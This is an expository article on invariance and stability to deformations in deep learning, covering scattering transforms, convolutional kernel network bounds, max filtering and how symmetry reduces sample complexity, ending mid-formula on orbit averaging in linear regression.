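# Invariance and stability to deformations in deep learning: how far they reduce the data needed to learn

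## Invariance, deformations and sample complexity

A machine-learning system is invariant to a change in its input, such as a sideways shift of an image, if its output stays exactly the same. It is stable to deformations if slightly warping the input changes the output only slightly. Both properties matter in the theory of deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on examples, because they affect how many examples the training needs.

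Before it assigns a label, a network turns an image into a representation, a list of numbers computed from the pixels. Shifting or slightly bending an image does not change its label. If the representation also stays the same, or nearly the same, the network has fewer cases to tell apart and should therefore need fewer labelled examples.

Two lines of work gave the argument its present form. *Group Invariant Scattering* (Mallat, 2011) and *Invariant Scattering Convolution Networks* (Bruna and Mallat, 2012) developed the mathematics of stability to deformations using the scattering transform. Tomaso Poggio's group at MIT argued that invariance reduces the number of examples needed to learn, most fully in *Unsupervised learning of invariant representations with low sample complexity* (Anselmi, Leibo and colleagues, 2013).

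### A digit, shifted and bent

A handwritten 1 in a black-and-white image of 16 by 16 pixels might be a vertical stroke two pixels wide and ten tall, with its 20 ink pixels set to 1 and the blank pixels set to 0. Moving the stroke two pixels to the right blanks all 20 ink pixels and fills 20 blank ones, so 40 of the 256 values change. Erasing the digit would change only 20. The shifted 1 is therefore further from the original than a blank image is under the usual measure, Euclidean distance (the square root of the summed squared pixel differences).

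We can instead bend the original stroke by leaving its bottom three rows in place, moving the next four rows one pixel to the right, and moving the top three rows two pixels. Moving a row by one pixel changes two values, and moving it by two changes four. The bend therefore changes 20 values in all, as many as erasing the digit, but anyone would still read the bent stroke as a 1.

The same happens with real digits. Simard, Le Cun and Denker, in *Efficient Pattern Recognition Using a New Transformation Distance*, show a 9 that is closer in pixel distance to a 4 than to another 9, because the two 9s differ in angle and thickness. They also tested a classifier that gives each image the label of the nearest of 9,709 training images. On 2,007 test digits from US mail, its error rate was 5.9% with Euclidean distance and 2.6% with a distance largely insensitive to small shifts, rotations, changes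 of thickness and a few similar changes. Two people who labelled the same test images had an error rate of 2.5%. Both versions of the classifier used the same training images, so the experiment shows that invariance lowers the error at a fixed amount of data, but not how many examples it saves.

### Invariance, equivariance and groups

For an input x and a transformation g, g·x denotes the transformed input. A function f is *invariant* to g if f(g·x) = f(x) for every x. It is *equivariant* to g if f(g·x) = g·f(x) for every x, meaning that transforming the input transforms the output in the corresponding way. A function that names the digit in an image should be invariant to shifts, while one that marks which pixels belong to the digit should be equivariant, because the marks must move with the digit.

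Combining transformations that preserve a label gives another transformation that preserves it. For example, if shifting an image by one pixel preserves its label, so does shifting it twice or shifting it back. A set of transformations is a *symmetry group*, written G, if it contains the identity (doing nothing) and is closed under combining and undoing. If G is finite, |G| is the number of its members. Rotations by quarter turns form a group of four. Shifts of a 16 by 16 image form a group of 256 if pixels that leave one edge re-enter at the opposite edge, a convention theorists adopt because it makes every shift reversible.

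The *orbit* of an image is the set of all versions of it that the group produces. Under those shifts, the orbit of the 1 has 256 members. Two orbits are either identical or share no images, as Anselmi and colleagues note, so the orbits divide the space of images into separate sets. An invariant function has the same value for every image in an orbit.

The right group of transformations depends on the task. *Geometric Deep Learning* (Bronstein, Bruna and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of tissue slides, which a technician may place under the microscope either side up, so mirror images are equivalent. Reflecting a road sign, however, can change its meaning. Many objects keep the same label when rotated, but rotating a 6 by 180 degrees turns it into a 9.

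### Deformations and their size

A shift moves every point by the same amount, while a *deformation*, such as the bend, can move different points by different amounts. If x(u) is the brightness of the image at position u, and the *displacement field* τ(u) gives the length and direction of the move there, then the deformed image is x(u − τ(u)). Its brightness at u equals the original's brightness at u − τ(u). The theory covers only smooth, reversible warpings, called diffeomorphisms.

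A deformation that moves each point u to u − τ(u) changes shapes in an image only when neighbouring points move by different amounts. If τ is the same everywhere, the image only shifts, however far it moves. The greatest distance that any point moves is therefore a poor measure of deformation. The gradient ∇τ is a better one because it measures how quickly the displacement varies from place to place. Let s be the largest value of |∇τ| over the image. Mallat (2016) points out in *Understanding Deep Convolutional Networks* that the deformation then multiplies the distance between any two points by a factor between 1 − s and 1 + s. If s is below 1, the deformation is reversible.

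The two-pixel shift of the 1 has s = 0. A smooth version of the bend, whose displacement grows steadily from zero to two pixels over ten rows, has s of about 0.2, so no length in the digit changes by more than about a fifth. A fine ripple that moves points back and forth by at most half a pixel, repeating every four pixels, has s of about 0.79, and in places it stretches or squeezes the stroke by more than three quarters. The ripple has the smallest maximum displacement of the three deformations but by far the largest gradient.

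It may seem natural to ask for exact invariance to all small deformations. That request defeats itself, because small deformations do not form a group: a slight bend, repeated often enough, becomes a large one. A function that stayed constant under every slight bend of every image would stay constant under large bends too, and a large enough deformation turns a one into a seven, in an example from Bruna and Mallat. The workable requirement is *stability to deformations*. Write Φ for the representation and x_τ for the deformed image. Φ is stable if

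‖Φ(x_τ) − Φ(x)‖ ≤ C ‖x‖ sup|∇τ|,

where the bars ‖·‖ denote length, sup|∇τ| is the number s from above, and the constant C is the same for all images and all deformations with s below 1. A constant τ makes the right-hand side zero, so the inequality includes exact invariance to shifts. Versions differ in detail. Mallat adds a term for the second derivatives of τ. For representations that are invariant only to shifts within a limited range, Sifre and Mallat (2014), in *Rigid-Motion Scattering for Texture Classification*, also include the displacement itself, divided by that range.

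Invariance to shifts removes little of the variation among images, because two numbers are enough to specify any shift of a flat image. No finite list of numbers can specify every smooth deformation, so Mallat treats stability to small deformations as a much stronger constraint on the function to be learned.

### Sample complexity and the curse of dimensionality

The *sample complexity* of a learning problem is the number of training examples a method needs to reduce its error on new inputs to a chosen level. Without any assumption about the function that produces the labels, no number is enough, because the labels already seen place no limit on the rest. The mildest common assumption is the *Lipschitz condition*, |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L ‖x − x′‖ for some constant L, which means that nearby inputs have nearby outputs. Stability to deformations has the same form, but uses the size of the deformation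 instead of the distance between inputs. This difference matters for the shifted 1, which is far from the original in pixel distance, so the ordinary Lipschitz condition allows the two images to have quite different outputs.

To estimate how many examples a learner needs under the Lipschitz condition, suppose that L = 1 and that inputs fill a unit cube in d dimensions, one dimension per pixel. An example with a known output determines f to within ε everywhere in a ball of radius ε around it. To know f to that accuracy throughout the cube, the learner needs enough examples for these balls to cover the cube. The smallest number of balls that does so is the *covering number*. Because the cube has volume 1, the covering number is at least 1 divided by the volume of one ball.

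| Dimensions d | Balls of radius 0.1 needed to cover the cube, at least | Growth in data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32 | 4 times |
| 10 | 3.9 billion | 1,024 times |
| 100 | 4 × 10^139 | 1.3 × 10^30 times |

A radius of 0.1 is small in 100 dimensions, where opposite corners of the cube are 10 apart, but even with balls of radius 1, the length of the cube's side, the count is still at least 4 × 10^39. A better method can't avoid this growth, because a Lipschitz function may have a small bump or a small dip wherever the examples leave a gap, and the training labels are the same either way. Bronstein and colleagues give the resulting sample complexity as proportional to ε^(−d), which is the source of the table's last column. This exponential growth with dimension is called the *curse of dimensionality*. Assuming that f has s derivatives (a different s from the one above)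 reduces the exponent from d to d/s, but this avoids the exponential growth only if s grows in proportion to d, which Bronstein and colleagues consider unrealistic.

The 16 by 16 digit already has 256 dimensions, and a photograph may have millions. Since networks do learn from feasible amounts of data, the functions they learn must have more structure than the Lipschitz condition describes. Invariance and stability are candidates for that structure, but researchers disagree on how much of it they account for. According to *Mathematics of Deep Learning* (2017), the geometric assumptions behind convolutional networks give them a sample complexity that avoids the curse of dimensionality. Bronstein and colleagues hold that stability to deformations alone is not enough, because too many functions still satisfy it. *Learning Multi-Index Models with Hyper-Kernel Ridge Regression* (2025) presents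 a similar view of invariance.

Covering numbers give the phrase "too many functions" a precise meaning. They apply to sets of functions as well as sets of points, given a distance between functions, such as the root-mean-square difference between their outputs. The logarithm of the covering number is the *metric entropy*, which Hammond (2026) uses in *Geometric Stability and Sample Complexity for Compositional Function Priors* to bound the error of a learned function. Requiring invariance removes candidate functions, and the reduction in data needed depends on how much this lowers the covering number.

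### Kernel ridge regression

Deriving sample complexities for deep networks directly is hard, so much of the theory works with a simpler method, *kernel ridge regression*. Its starting point is a kernel, a formula K(x, x′) that scores how similar two inputs are. The prediction for a new input is a weighted sum of its similarities to the training inputs. Given n examples with inputs x_i and labels y_i, the method chooses the function f that minimises

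(1/n) Σ_i (f(x_i) − y_i)² + λ‖f‖².

The sum penalises errors on the training examples. The kernel determines which kinds of variation in f make the norm ‖f‖ large, and λ sets the balance between fitting the examples and keeping the norm small.

Theorists like the method because finding the best f amounts to solving a system of linear equations, and because its expected error depends on quantities that they can often calculate from the kernel. It is also directly linked to neural networks with one hidden layer whose units output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. If the hidden units have random weights and only the output weights are trained, with a penalty on their size, then the network becomes kernel ridge regression with the arc-cosine kernel as the number of units grows without limit. *On the Sample Complexity of Learning under Invariance and Geometric Stability*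 (Bietti, Venturi and Bruna, 2021) uses this kernel as a standard example.

The kernel used as a stand-in for the network is fixed before training, whereas a network of ordinary width adjusts its features during training. The network might therefore learn an invariance that the kernel lacks, which results derived from the kernel would not account for.

### Convolution and pooling

Convolutional networks, which became the standard design for images in the 2010s and are still widely used, build in part of the desired invariance. Suppose a layer takes a 16 by 16 image and produces 256 output values. If every output depends on every pixel, the layer has 65,536 weights. With *locality*, each output depends only on a small neighbourhood, say 3 by 3 pixels, which reduces the number to 2,304. *Weight sharing* uses the same nine weights, called a filter, at every position, so the layer has only nine.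 Sliding a filter across the image and taking the weighted sum at each position is a *convolution*. Because the filter is the same everywhere, shifting the image shifts the outputs by the same amount, so the layer is equivariant to shifts, apart from effects at the edges. *Pooling* then combines nearby outputs into one by taking their average or maximum. Pooling over a small window makes the output less sensitive to small shifts, while pooling over the whole image discards position and so turns equivariance into invariance.

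Stability to deformations is harder to prove. According to *Mathematics of Deep Learning*, it has been proved for networks whose filters are wavelets, short waves confined to a small region, but not for convolutional filters in general.

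## How a representation can be made stable to deformations

A representation can be exactly invariant to shifts and still change drastically under a slight stretch. The standard example is the modulus of the Fourier transform. Mallat analyses it in *Group Invariant Scattering*, then builds a representation that avoids the problem.

### Why invariance is not enough

The Fourier transform expresses a signal as a sum of waves. For each wave it gives a complex number whose size (the modulus) is the wave's strength and whose angle (the phase) gives the position of its crests. Shifting the signal moves the crests but leaves the strengths unchanged. A representation that keeps only the moduli is therefore exactly invariant to shifts of any length.

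Stretching a signal replaces x(u) with x((1 − s)u). The displacement is τ(u) = su, and its gradient is s everywhere. With s = 0.01, every length in an image grows by about 1%, which few people would notice. A wave of frequency ξ becomes a wave of frequency (1 − s)ξ, so its place in the Fourier transform moves by sξ, which is larger for finer patterns.

Whether this matters depends on the pattern's bandwidth, the width of the frequency band it occupies. A patch of stripes that fades out smoothly at its edges has a band centred on ξ, and smaller patches have wider bands. A patch about half as wide as the image has a bandwidth of roughly 2 cycles per image width. If the stripes have a frequency of 10 cycles per image width, the stretch moves the band by 0.1, a twentieth of its width, and the moduli barely change. If the frequency is 1,000 cycles, which requires an image several thousand pixels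 wide, the band moves by 10, or five times its width. The old and new bands then don't overlap, and the distance between the two sets of moduli is about √2 ‖x‖, which is more than the distance of ‖x‖ between the original moduli and those of a blank image.

Stability would require this distance to be at most C s ‖x‖, so C would have to be at least 141. With s = 0.0001 and a frequency of 100,000 cycles, the band again moves by 10, and C would have to be at least 14,142. The required C grows without limit as patterns get finer, so no single constant works for all signals.

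### Mallat's stability condition

Mallat places two requirements on a representation Φ. The first is that ‖Φ(x) − Φ(y)‖ ≤ ‖x − y‖ for any two signals, so that adding a little noise to an image changes its representation by no more than the size of the noise. The second is the earlier stability condition with a term for the second derivatives of τ:

‖Φ(x_τ) − Φ(x)‖ ≤ C ‖x‖ (sup|∇τ| + sup|Hτ|).

The constant C may depend on the region that contains the signals. Hτ is the Hessian, the collection of these second derivatives, and it measures how quickly the stretching changes from point to point. It is zero for a uniform stretch. The half-pixel ripple from the earlier comparison goes from its greatest stretching to its greatest squeezing within two pixels, and its Hessian reaches about 1.2 per pixel.

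As in the simpler version, the right-hand side does not depend on the size of the overall shift, because Φ is invariant to shifts and a constant displacement does not change either derivative.

It is difficult to meet both requirements while keeping enough information to tell images apart, especially in the fine detail where the Fourier modulus fails. A representation that sends every image to zero meets both perfectly but keeps no information.

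### The scattering transform

Mallat's solution, the scattering transform, applies three operations and then repeats them.

**Wavelets.** The first operation is a convolution of the signal with a family of wavelets. Each wavelet is a short wave under a smooth envelope, and its values average to zero. The family consists of stretched and rotated copies of one wavelet. For images, each size is usually twice the last. Halving a wavelet's size doubles both its frequency and its bandwidth, so bandwidth stays proportional to frequency. The table compares the effect of the 1% stretch on a component with a fixed bandwidth of 2 and on a wavelet whose bandwidth is half its frequency.

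| Frequency ξ | Movement under a 1% stretch | Movement as a share of a fixed bandwidth of 2 | Movement as a share of a wavelet's bandwidth, ξ/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 5% | 2% |
| 100 | 1 | 50% | 2% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 500% | 2% |

A 1% stretch therefore has a small effect on the wavelet outputs at every frequency. However, a single wavelet no longer distinguishes between fine patterns of similar frequency. The wavelets can still preserve the full norm of the signal when combined with an average that covers the lowest frequencies. Their outputs are equivariant to shifts but not yet invariant.

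**Modulus.** Averaging the wavelet outputs over all positions would give invariance, but the average would always be zero because each wavelet averages to zero. Mallat notes that every linear shift-invariant quantity computed from these outputs is also zero, so the next operation has to be nonlinear. The scattering transform takes the modulus of the output at each position, which removes the rapid oscillation and leaves its envelope, a slowly varying, nonnegative curve that is high where the pattern is strong.

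Using the modulus as the nonlinearity avoids instability to deformations because it acts on each position separately, so deforming the signal before taking the modulus gives the same result as deforming it afterwards. The modulus also never increases the distance between two signals. Multiplying the output by an opposite wave whose phase is matched to the signal would also cancel the oscillation, but averaging would then give the Fourier modulus, which is unstable to deformations.

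**Local averaging.** The third operation averages the envelope over a window of width 2^J. Shifts much shorter than the window then have little effect, and this effect goes to zero as the window grows. But averaging discards the variation of the envelope within the window. Suppose a signal contains a strong wave of frequency 100 and a weaker one of frequency 110, and one wavelet responds to both. The envelope then rises and falls at frequency 10, the difference between the two. Averaging over a wide window removes this beat and most of the evidence that there were two waves.

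**Repetition.** To recover what the average removed, the scattering transform applies a second set of wavelets to the envelope before averaging it. A wavelet of frequency 10 responds to the beat, and the modulus of its output is proportional to the strength of the weaker wave. Averaging this second envelope gives another nearly invariant number. It too discards some variation, which a third round can recover, and so on. The complete representation consists of the averages from every round:

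x ⋆ φ, |x ⋆ ψ₁| ⋆ φ, ||x ⋆ ψ₁| ⋆ ψ₂| ⋆ φ, …

Here ⋆ denotes convolution, φ is the averaging window, and ψ₁ and ψ₂ range over all the wavelets in the family. The representation has the structure of a convolutional network, except that its filters are fixed instead of learned and every layer produces outputs.

Each round moves the signal's energy (its squared norm) towards lower frequencies, where the averages capture it. For suitable wavelets, Mallat proves that the energies of all the averages add up to the energy of the original signal. In image and audio applications, little energy is left to capture after three rounds.

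The resulting representation is stable. Let m be the number of layers of averages, counting x ⋆ φ as the first, and suppose that sup|∇τ| is at most 1/2. Leaving out a logarithmic factor on the gradient term, the bound is

‖Φ(x_τ) − Φ(x)‖ ≤ C m ‖x‖ (2^(−J) sup|τ| + sup|∇τ| + sup|Hτ|).

The first term is the remaining sensitivity to displacement, which halves each time the window doubles in width. For signals in a bounded region, this term is unnecessary when the window is at least as wide as sup|τ| divided by sup|∇τ|. For the smooth bend of the handwritten 1, this ratio is 2 divided by 0.2, or 10 pixels, so a window of 16 pixels is enough. Mallat also shows that a uniform stretch changes the representation by an amount of the order of s‖x‖, so the transform is stable to stretching but not invariant to it.

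Mallat's theorems assume wavelets that satisfy a strict admissibility condition, which he verifies for one wavelet in one dimension. In *On Generalizations of the Nonwindowed Scattering Transform*, Chua, Hirn and Little (2022) write that they know of no wavelet in the literature that satisfies it in two or more dimensions, which includes images. They prove a weaker form of stability under milder conditions, for a variant of the scattering transform with a fixed number of layers. The change in the representation goes to zero as the derivatives of τ do, but not necessarily in proportion.

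Bruna and Mallat tested the scattering transform, followed by a simple classifier, on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. It made fewer errors than the convolutional networks of the time when labelled digits were scarce, and the gap narrowed as the training set grew. This is consistent with the idea that stability reduces the data needed, but scattering also has no filters to learn, and the experiment does not separate the two effects. On varied photographs, networks with learned filters have since been clearly more accurate than fixed scattering with a simple classifier. Scattering has remained useful where the symmetries of a problem are known in advance. One example from Chua and colleagues is predicting the energy of a molecule, which does not depend on the molecule's position or orientation and changes little when its atoms move slightly.

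### A stability bound for convolutional kernel networks

Most networks learn their filters, so a theory restricted to wavelets does not cover them. Bietti and Mairal (2017), in *Group Invariance, Stability to Deformations, and Complexity of Deep Convolutional Representations*, prove a similar bound for a more general design, the convolutional kernel network. Each layer has three steps:

1. It extracts a patch, a small neighbourhood of the previous layer's output, around every position.
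2. It maps each patch to a point in a high-dimensional space where the inner product of two points equals a kernel, the similarity score used in kernel ridge regression.
3. It pools the results with a Gaussian average of width σ_k, where k is the number of the layer.

None of these steps increases the distance between two signals. The analysis also assumes that the input has already passed through a slight blur of width σ₀, as happens in any camera. For m layers and sup|∇τ| ≤ 1/2, the bound is

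‖Φ(x_τ) − Φ(x)‖ ≤ (C₁ (1 + m) sup|∇τ| + (C₂/σ_m) sup|τ|) ‖x‖.

Mairal (2019), in *Invariance and Stability to Deformations of Deep Convolutional Representations*, traces the second term to the last pooling step. All three steps are equivariant to shifts, so only the last pooling step limits how much a shift changes the representation. Its output varies slowly over distances shorter than σ_m, so a small shift changes it little. The second term plays the same role as 2^(−J) sup|τ| in Mallat's bound.

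A deformation is harder because only the kernel mapping, which treats each position separately, is equivariant to it. The proof moves the deformation through the network one layer at a time, from input to output, and adds up the errors. Later layers cannot amplify these errors because they never increase distances. Patch extraction alone could cause a large error, since the deformation moves the centre and edge of a patch by different amounts, and in a finely textured image even a small mismatch changes the values completely. But pooling in the previous layer has already smoothed away detail finer than σ_(k−1), so the error is at most C₁ sup|∇τ| ‖x‖ as long as the patch radius is at most κσ_(k−1) for some fixed number κ. Each of the m layers contributes one such error and the final pooling contributes another, which gives the factor 1 + m.

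Taken alone, the factor 1 + m suggests that depth harms stability. Patch size reverses this conclusion. For images, C₁ grows roughly as κ³, so large patches are costly. Small patches require more layers to reach the same final pooling width, but the number of layers grows only logarithmically. If each layer reduces the resolution by a factor equal to its patch size, then σ_m/σ₀ is about κ^m. Suppose that the final pooling width must be 729 times the initial blur:

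| Relative patch size κ | Layers needed, m | κ³(1 + m) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 189 |
| 9 | 3 | 2,916 |
| 27 | 2 | 59,049 |

By this estimate, six layers of small patches have a bound about 15 times lower than three layers of medium patches. Bietti and Mairal point out that this agrees with the common use of 3 by 3 filters in deep networks. But the estimate compares upper bounds for the worst possible image, so the actual difference between two such networks could be much smaller.

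They also measured the stability of a two-layer version on artificially deformed handwritten digits. The distance between the representations of a digit and its deformed copies grew almost in proportion to the size of the deformation, as in the bound. Larger patches made the representation less stable, and coarser pooling in the last layer reduced the additional effect of shifts. Deformed copies of a 5 were closest to the original, followed by other people's 5s and then by images of other digits.

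Unlike Mallat's result, this bound has no Hessian term and does not require wavelets, but it depends on the initial blur, σ₀. Mallat's constant holds however fine the detail in the signal is, while the bound of Bietti and Mairal weakens as σ₀ decreases, though only logarithmically, because more layers are needed to reach a given pooling width.

### From the representation to the prediction

A stable representation does not guarantee a stable prediction, because the last stage of a model can magnify small differences. In a kernel method, the prediction is an inner product between the representation and a vector of weights, f(x) = ⟨f, Φ(x)⟩, where f stands for both the function and its weights. For two inputs x and x′,

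|f(x) − f(x′)| = |⟨f, Φ(x) − Φ(x′)⟩| ≤ ‖f‖ ‖Φ(x) − Φ(x′)‖.

The inequality follows from Cauchy–Schwarz, since an inner product is at most the product of the two vectors' lengths. The change in the output is therefore at most the predictor's norm times the change in the representation. Setting x′ = x_τ and inserting the stability bound limits how much a deformation can change the prediction. The inequality also implies that if two images have representations 0.1 apart but need outputs of +1 and −1, then ‖f‖ must be at least 20. Giving different labels to an image and a slightly deformed copy thus requires a predictor with a large norm.

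The same norm appears in bounds on generalisation, the performance of a model on new inputs. In one that Bietti and Mairal use, the labels are +1 and −1, and the margin of an example is its label multiplied by the model's output, so a large margin means a confident and correct answer. For n training examples and any chosen margin γ, with high probability,

error on new inputs ≤ share of training examples with a margin below γ + O(‖f‖ R / (γ√n)) + a small term.

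R is the root-mean-square length of the training representations, and O(·) hides a constant factor. The version of the bound that uses ‖f‖ itself, measured after training, also has logarithmic factors. The middle term stays the same if ‖f‖ halves and n falls to a quarter. The bound therefore implies that a problem needs fewer examples if a predictor of small norm can solve it with a good margin.

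The stability bound and the generalisation bound do not together show that stability reduces the number of examples needed. The stability bound limits how much a predictor of a given norm can vary under deformations. It does not give the norm that a predictor needs to fit the labels, and a stable representation that had discarded useful detail might require a very large one. The generalisation bound holds for any kernel, stable or not. To estimate the saving, one would have to show that the true labelling function has a smaller norm under the stable kernel than under an unstable one, or that the stable kernel leaves fewer functions to choose from. Even then, a smaller upper bound on the error would not prove that the less stable method needs more data. Bietti and Mairal conclude only that few samples may be enough if a stable function is enough to do well on the training set. Bietti, Venturi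 and Bruna later derived sample bounds for stable kernels.

The norm is also hard to control in ordinary networks. Some networks with smooth activation functions belong to the set of functions that the kernel defines, so they have such a norm, but nobody can compute it exactly for a large network. For the more common networks whose units set negative values to zero, Bietti and Mairal prove a stability bound that replaces ‖f‖ with the norm of the last layer's weights times a product of spectral norms. A layer's spectral norm is the largest factor by which its weights can lengthen a vector. If ten layers each have a spectral norm of 2, the product is 1,024, and the bound allows a small deformation to change the output greatly.

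A guarantee therefore exists for learned filters, but its strength depends on their values after training. Standard training does not keep these quantities small. A convolutional kernel network can do so more directly, by penalising the weights of its last layer. Bietti and Mairal suspect that ordinary trained networks have large norms, because tiny adversarial changes to the input can alter their predictions. How trained networks respond to deformations has to be measured separately, since a network can be far more stable than its worst-case bound.

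### Max filtering, and stability that comes from the signal

Taking a maximum instead of an average can also give a stable invariant. In *Group-invariant max filtering*, Cahill, Iverson and colleagues (2022) slide a template h over the image, compute the inner product at every position and keep only the largest value. Shifting the image changes where the maximum occurs but not its value, so the result is exactly invariant to shifts. In a convolutional network, this corresponds to one filter followed by max pooling over the whole image.

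They prove that, for deformations with sup|∇τ| ≤ 1/2, the value changes by at most C(h) ‖x‖ sup|∇τ|, where C(h) depends on the template. Like Bietti and Mairal's bound, this one has no Hessian term. Halving the distance between the crests of a rippling deformation, without changing the size of its gradient, doubles the Hessian and one term of Mallat's bound, but leaves the max-filtering bound unchanged. The proof is short because deforming the filtered image, like shifting it, only rearranges its values and cannot change their maximum. The error comes only from the difference between filtering a deformed image and deforming a filtered one, which is at most proportional to the gradient.

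The template has to be smooth and fade quickly away from its centre. For images, its values must fall at least as fast as the distance from the centre to the power −3/2, and its gradient at least as fast as that distance to the power −5/2. Cahill and colleagues show that, on periodic signals, a max filter whose template is a cosine wave gives exactly the Fourier modulus at the wave's frequency. The theorem does not apply to this template because a cosine wave never fades.

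A single maximum contains little information, so a useful representation needs many templates. Cahill and colleagues prove that, for a finite group acting on inputs of p numbers, almost any choice of 2p templates is enough to give any two different orbits different outputs. For 16 by 16 images with shifts that wrap around the edges, that is 512 templates.

Other bounds rely on the signals themselves being insensitive to deformations. Wiatowski and Bölcskei studied networks with much more general filters, nonlinearities and pooling than those of the scattering transform, and proved a deformation bound for band-limited signals, which contain no frequencies above a fixed limit. Such signals vary slowly, so moving each point a short distance changes the signal only slightly. If no layer increases the distance between its inputs, the representation changes no more than the signal does.

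Photographs are not band-limited, because they contain sharp edges. A common model for them is the cartoon function, which is smooth except for jumps along curves. If a straight black-and-white edge 100 pixels long moves by one pixel, 100 values change by 1, and the Euclidean distance between the old and new images is 10. If the edge moves by four pixels, the distance is 20. The distance grows with the square root of the displacement, so the bound is weaker than a proportional one, but it still goes to zero as the deformation shrinks. Ramakrishnan and Varrier (2026), in *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Based on the Special Affine Fourier Transform*, credit Grohs and colleagues with the first such result for networks, and extend both kinds of bound to networks built on a broader family of transforms, which includes the Fourier transform and the Fresnel transform from optics.

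These results cover many more networks than Mallat's theorem does, but they show less about what a network contributes. Bietti and Mairal object that Wiatowski and Bölcskei's bound does not depend on the gradient of the displacement and shows only that the representation is no more sensitive to deformations than the original signal. A representation that copied the pixels would satisfy such a bound without making learning any easier.

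## Why invariance should reduce the number of samples

The simplest arguments for needing fewer training examples concern exact invariance to a set of transformations, such as the 256 shifts of a 16 by 16 image.

### Counting orbits instead of images

A learner without built-in shift invariance has to learn the label of each shifted copy of a digit separately. If its output is the same for all shifted copies of an image (the image's orbit), one labelled copy determines the label of the whole orbit. The learner then has to cover only the set of orbits, and covering numbers measure how much smaller that task is.

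Let X₀ contain one image from each orbit, and let T be the number of transformations. The full set of inputs, X, then consists of T transformed copies of X₀. Two conditions make the count simple:

- Separation: images in different copies are always more than 2ε apart.
- No contraction: no transformation brings two images closer together.

Two images in the same ball of radius ε are at most 2ε apart, so under separation no ball can contain images from two copies. Each copy needs its own balls and, without contraction, at least as many of them as X₀ does. Writing N(·, ε) for the covering number,

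N(X, ε) ≥ T · N(X₀, ε).

An invariant learner needs balls only for X₀, so it has at least T times fewer regions to learn about.

Shifts that wrap around the edges only rearrange pixels, so they never shrink the distance between two images. Whether shifted copies need separate balls depends on the image and the radius. For the handwritten 1, the closest shifted copies are one pixel apart vertically and differ in four pixel values, so their distance is 2. With a radius below 1, covering the orbit takes 256 balls, while an invariant learner needs one. With a radius of 2 and balls centred on the images themselves, each ball also covers the copies one pixel above and below, so six balls cover the 16 vertical positions and 96 cover the whole orbit. The saving is smaller because some shifted copies are already close in ordinary distance.

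Sokolić, Giryes and colleagues (2016), in *Generalization Error of Invariant Classifiers*, turn this count into a bound on the gap between a classifier's training error and its expected error on new inputs. They assume that the outputs change no faster than the input, and that the classifier gets every training image right by a margin of at least γ. The margin keeps the label the same in the neighbourhood of each training image, so a larger γ allows larger balls. For m training examples and N_Y classes, with probability at least 1 − δ,

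gap ≤ √(2 ln 2 · N_Y · N(X, γ/2) / m) + √(2 ln(1/δ) / m).

For an invariant classifier, X₀ replaces X. If the separation and no-contraction conditions hold, the first term falls by a factor of at least √T for the same m. Since this term depends on the covering number divided by m, an invariant classifier can instead match the original value with 1/T as many examples.

Their illustration uses four shapes (a cross, a circle, a corner and a curve) in 16 by 16 images. The 256 shifts satisfy separation for any radius below 0.375, so the first term falls by a factor of 16. If each shape is its own class and no ball contains two shapes, an ordinary classifier needs about 568,000 examples to bring the first term to 0.1, and an invariant one needs about 2,200. The bound is evidently very loose, because the four shapes have only 1,024 shifted versions in total. Invariance to quarter turns does not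 reduce the number of examples needed for the circle and the cross, because they look the same after each turn.

Sokolić and colleagues also tested the predicted ratio on handwritten digits rotated by random multiples of 180, 90 or 45 degrees, which gives two, four or eight rotations. They compared an ordinary convolutional network with an invariant one, which processes every rotated copy of the input and averages the results. The invariant network was more accurate at every training-set size from 1,000 to 50,000, and the ratio between the two networks' gaps roughly followed √T. The ordinary network did worse than the theory predicts with few examples but better with many, and they suspect this is because it learns part of the invariance when it has enough data.

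In high dimensions, dividing the covering number by T makes little difference. The 100-dimensional cube needed at least 4 × 10^139 balls of radius 0.1, and dividing that by a million would still leave at least 4 × 10^133. Bietti and colleagues call bounds of this kind pessimistic under their own assumptions, because they grow exponentially with dimension. Their analysis takes account of how smooth the labelling function is, which a bound based on covering the whole input space cannot do. For a smooth enough function, the data needed grows much more slowly than the number of balls, and invariance still saves a factor of up to |G| in kernel regression.

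### Averaging a predictor over orbits

Elesedy and Zaidi (2021) object in *Provably Strict Generalisation Benefit for Equivariant Models* that bounds like that of Sokolić and colleagues describe only the worst case. On many ordinary problems, standard training might find a nearly invariant solution anyway, in which case building in the invariance would not help. They calculate the exact benefit of invariance for squared error.

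Take any predictor f and replace its output with the average over the orbit:

f̄(x) = (1/|G|) Σ_g f(g·x).

The averaged predictor f̄ is invariant, because transforming x only reorders the sum. The remainder, r = f − f̄, averages to zero over every orbit. Suppose that each label is y = f*(x) + noise, where f* is invariant and the noise has mean zero and is independent of x. Suppose also that the input distribution is invariant, so that all images in an orbit are equally likely. Writing E for the expected value and expanding the square gives

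E(y − f)² = E(y − f̄)² − 2E[(y − f̄)r] + E r².

The noise drops out of the middle term, leaving the expected value of (f* − f̄)r. On each orbit f* − f̄ is constant and r averages to zero, so this term is zero. Therefore

E(y − f)² − E(y − f̄)² = E r².

Removing the remainder lowers the squared error by the remainder's squared norm. For example, if the correct output is 1 for both an image and its mirror image, but a predictor gives 1 and 3, the average is 2 and the remainders are −1 and +1. If the two images are equally common, replacing both outputs with their average reduces the mean squared error from 2 to 1. This reduction of 1 equals the mean square of the remainders.

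Now suppose that the original orientation makes up 99% of the data. The predictor is wrong only on the rare mirror image, so its error is 0.04. The averaged predictor outputs 2 for both images and has an error of 1. The labels are still invariant, but the frequency-weighted average of r is no longer zero, so the middle term does not vanish. Lawrence, Hofgard and colleagues (2025), in *To Augment or Not to Augment?*, prove that in linear regression, averaging after training can then raise the expected error without limit. They also found strongly preferred orientations in several standard collections of molecules and 3D shapes.

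In *Symmetries in PAC-Bayesian Learning*, Beck and Ochs (2025) repair the result by weighting each member of an orbit by its probability in the data. In the example, the prediction becomes 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 3 = 1.02, and the error falls to 0.0004. They prove that this weighted average never raises the expected error under a convex loss such as squared error. However, a learner would have to know or estimate the weights.

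The formula for E r² holds for any fixed predictor, so it does not involve the number of training examples. To bring that in, Elesedy and Zaidi turn to linear regression with d independent, normally distributed inputs of equal variance. For n > d + 1 examples and noise of variance σ², averaging the least-squares solution lowers the expected error by

σ² · dim A / (n − d − 1),

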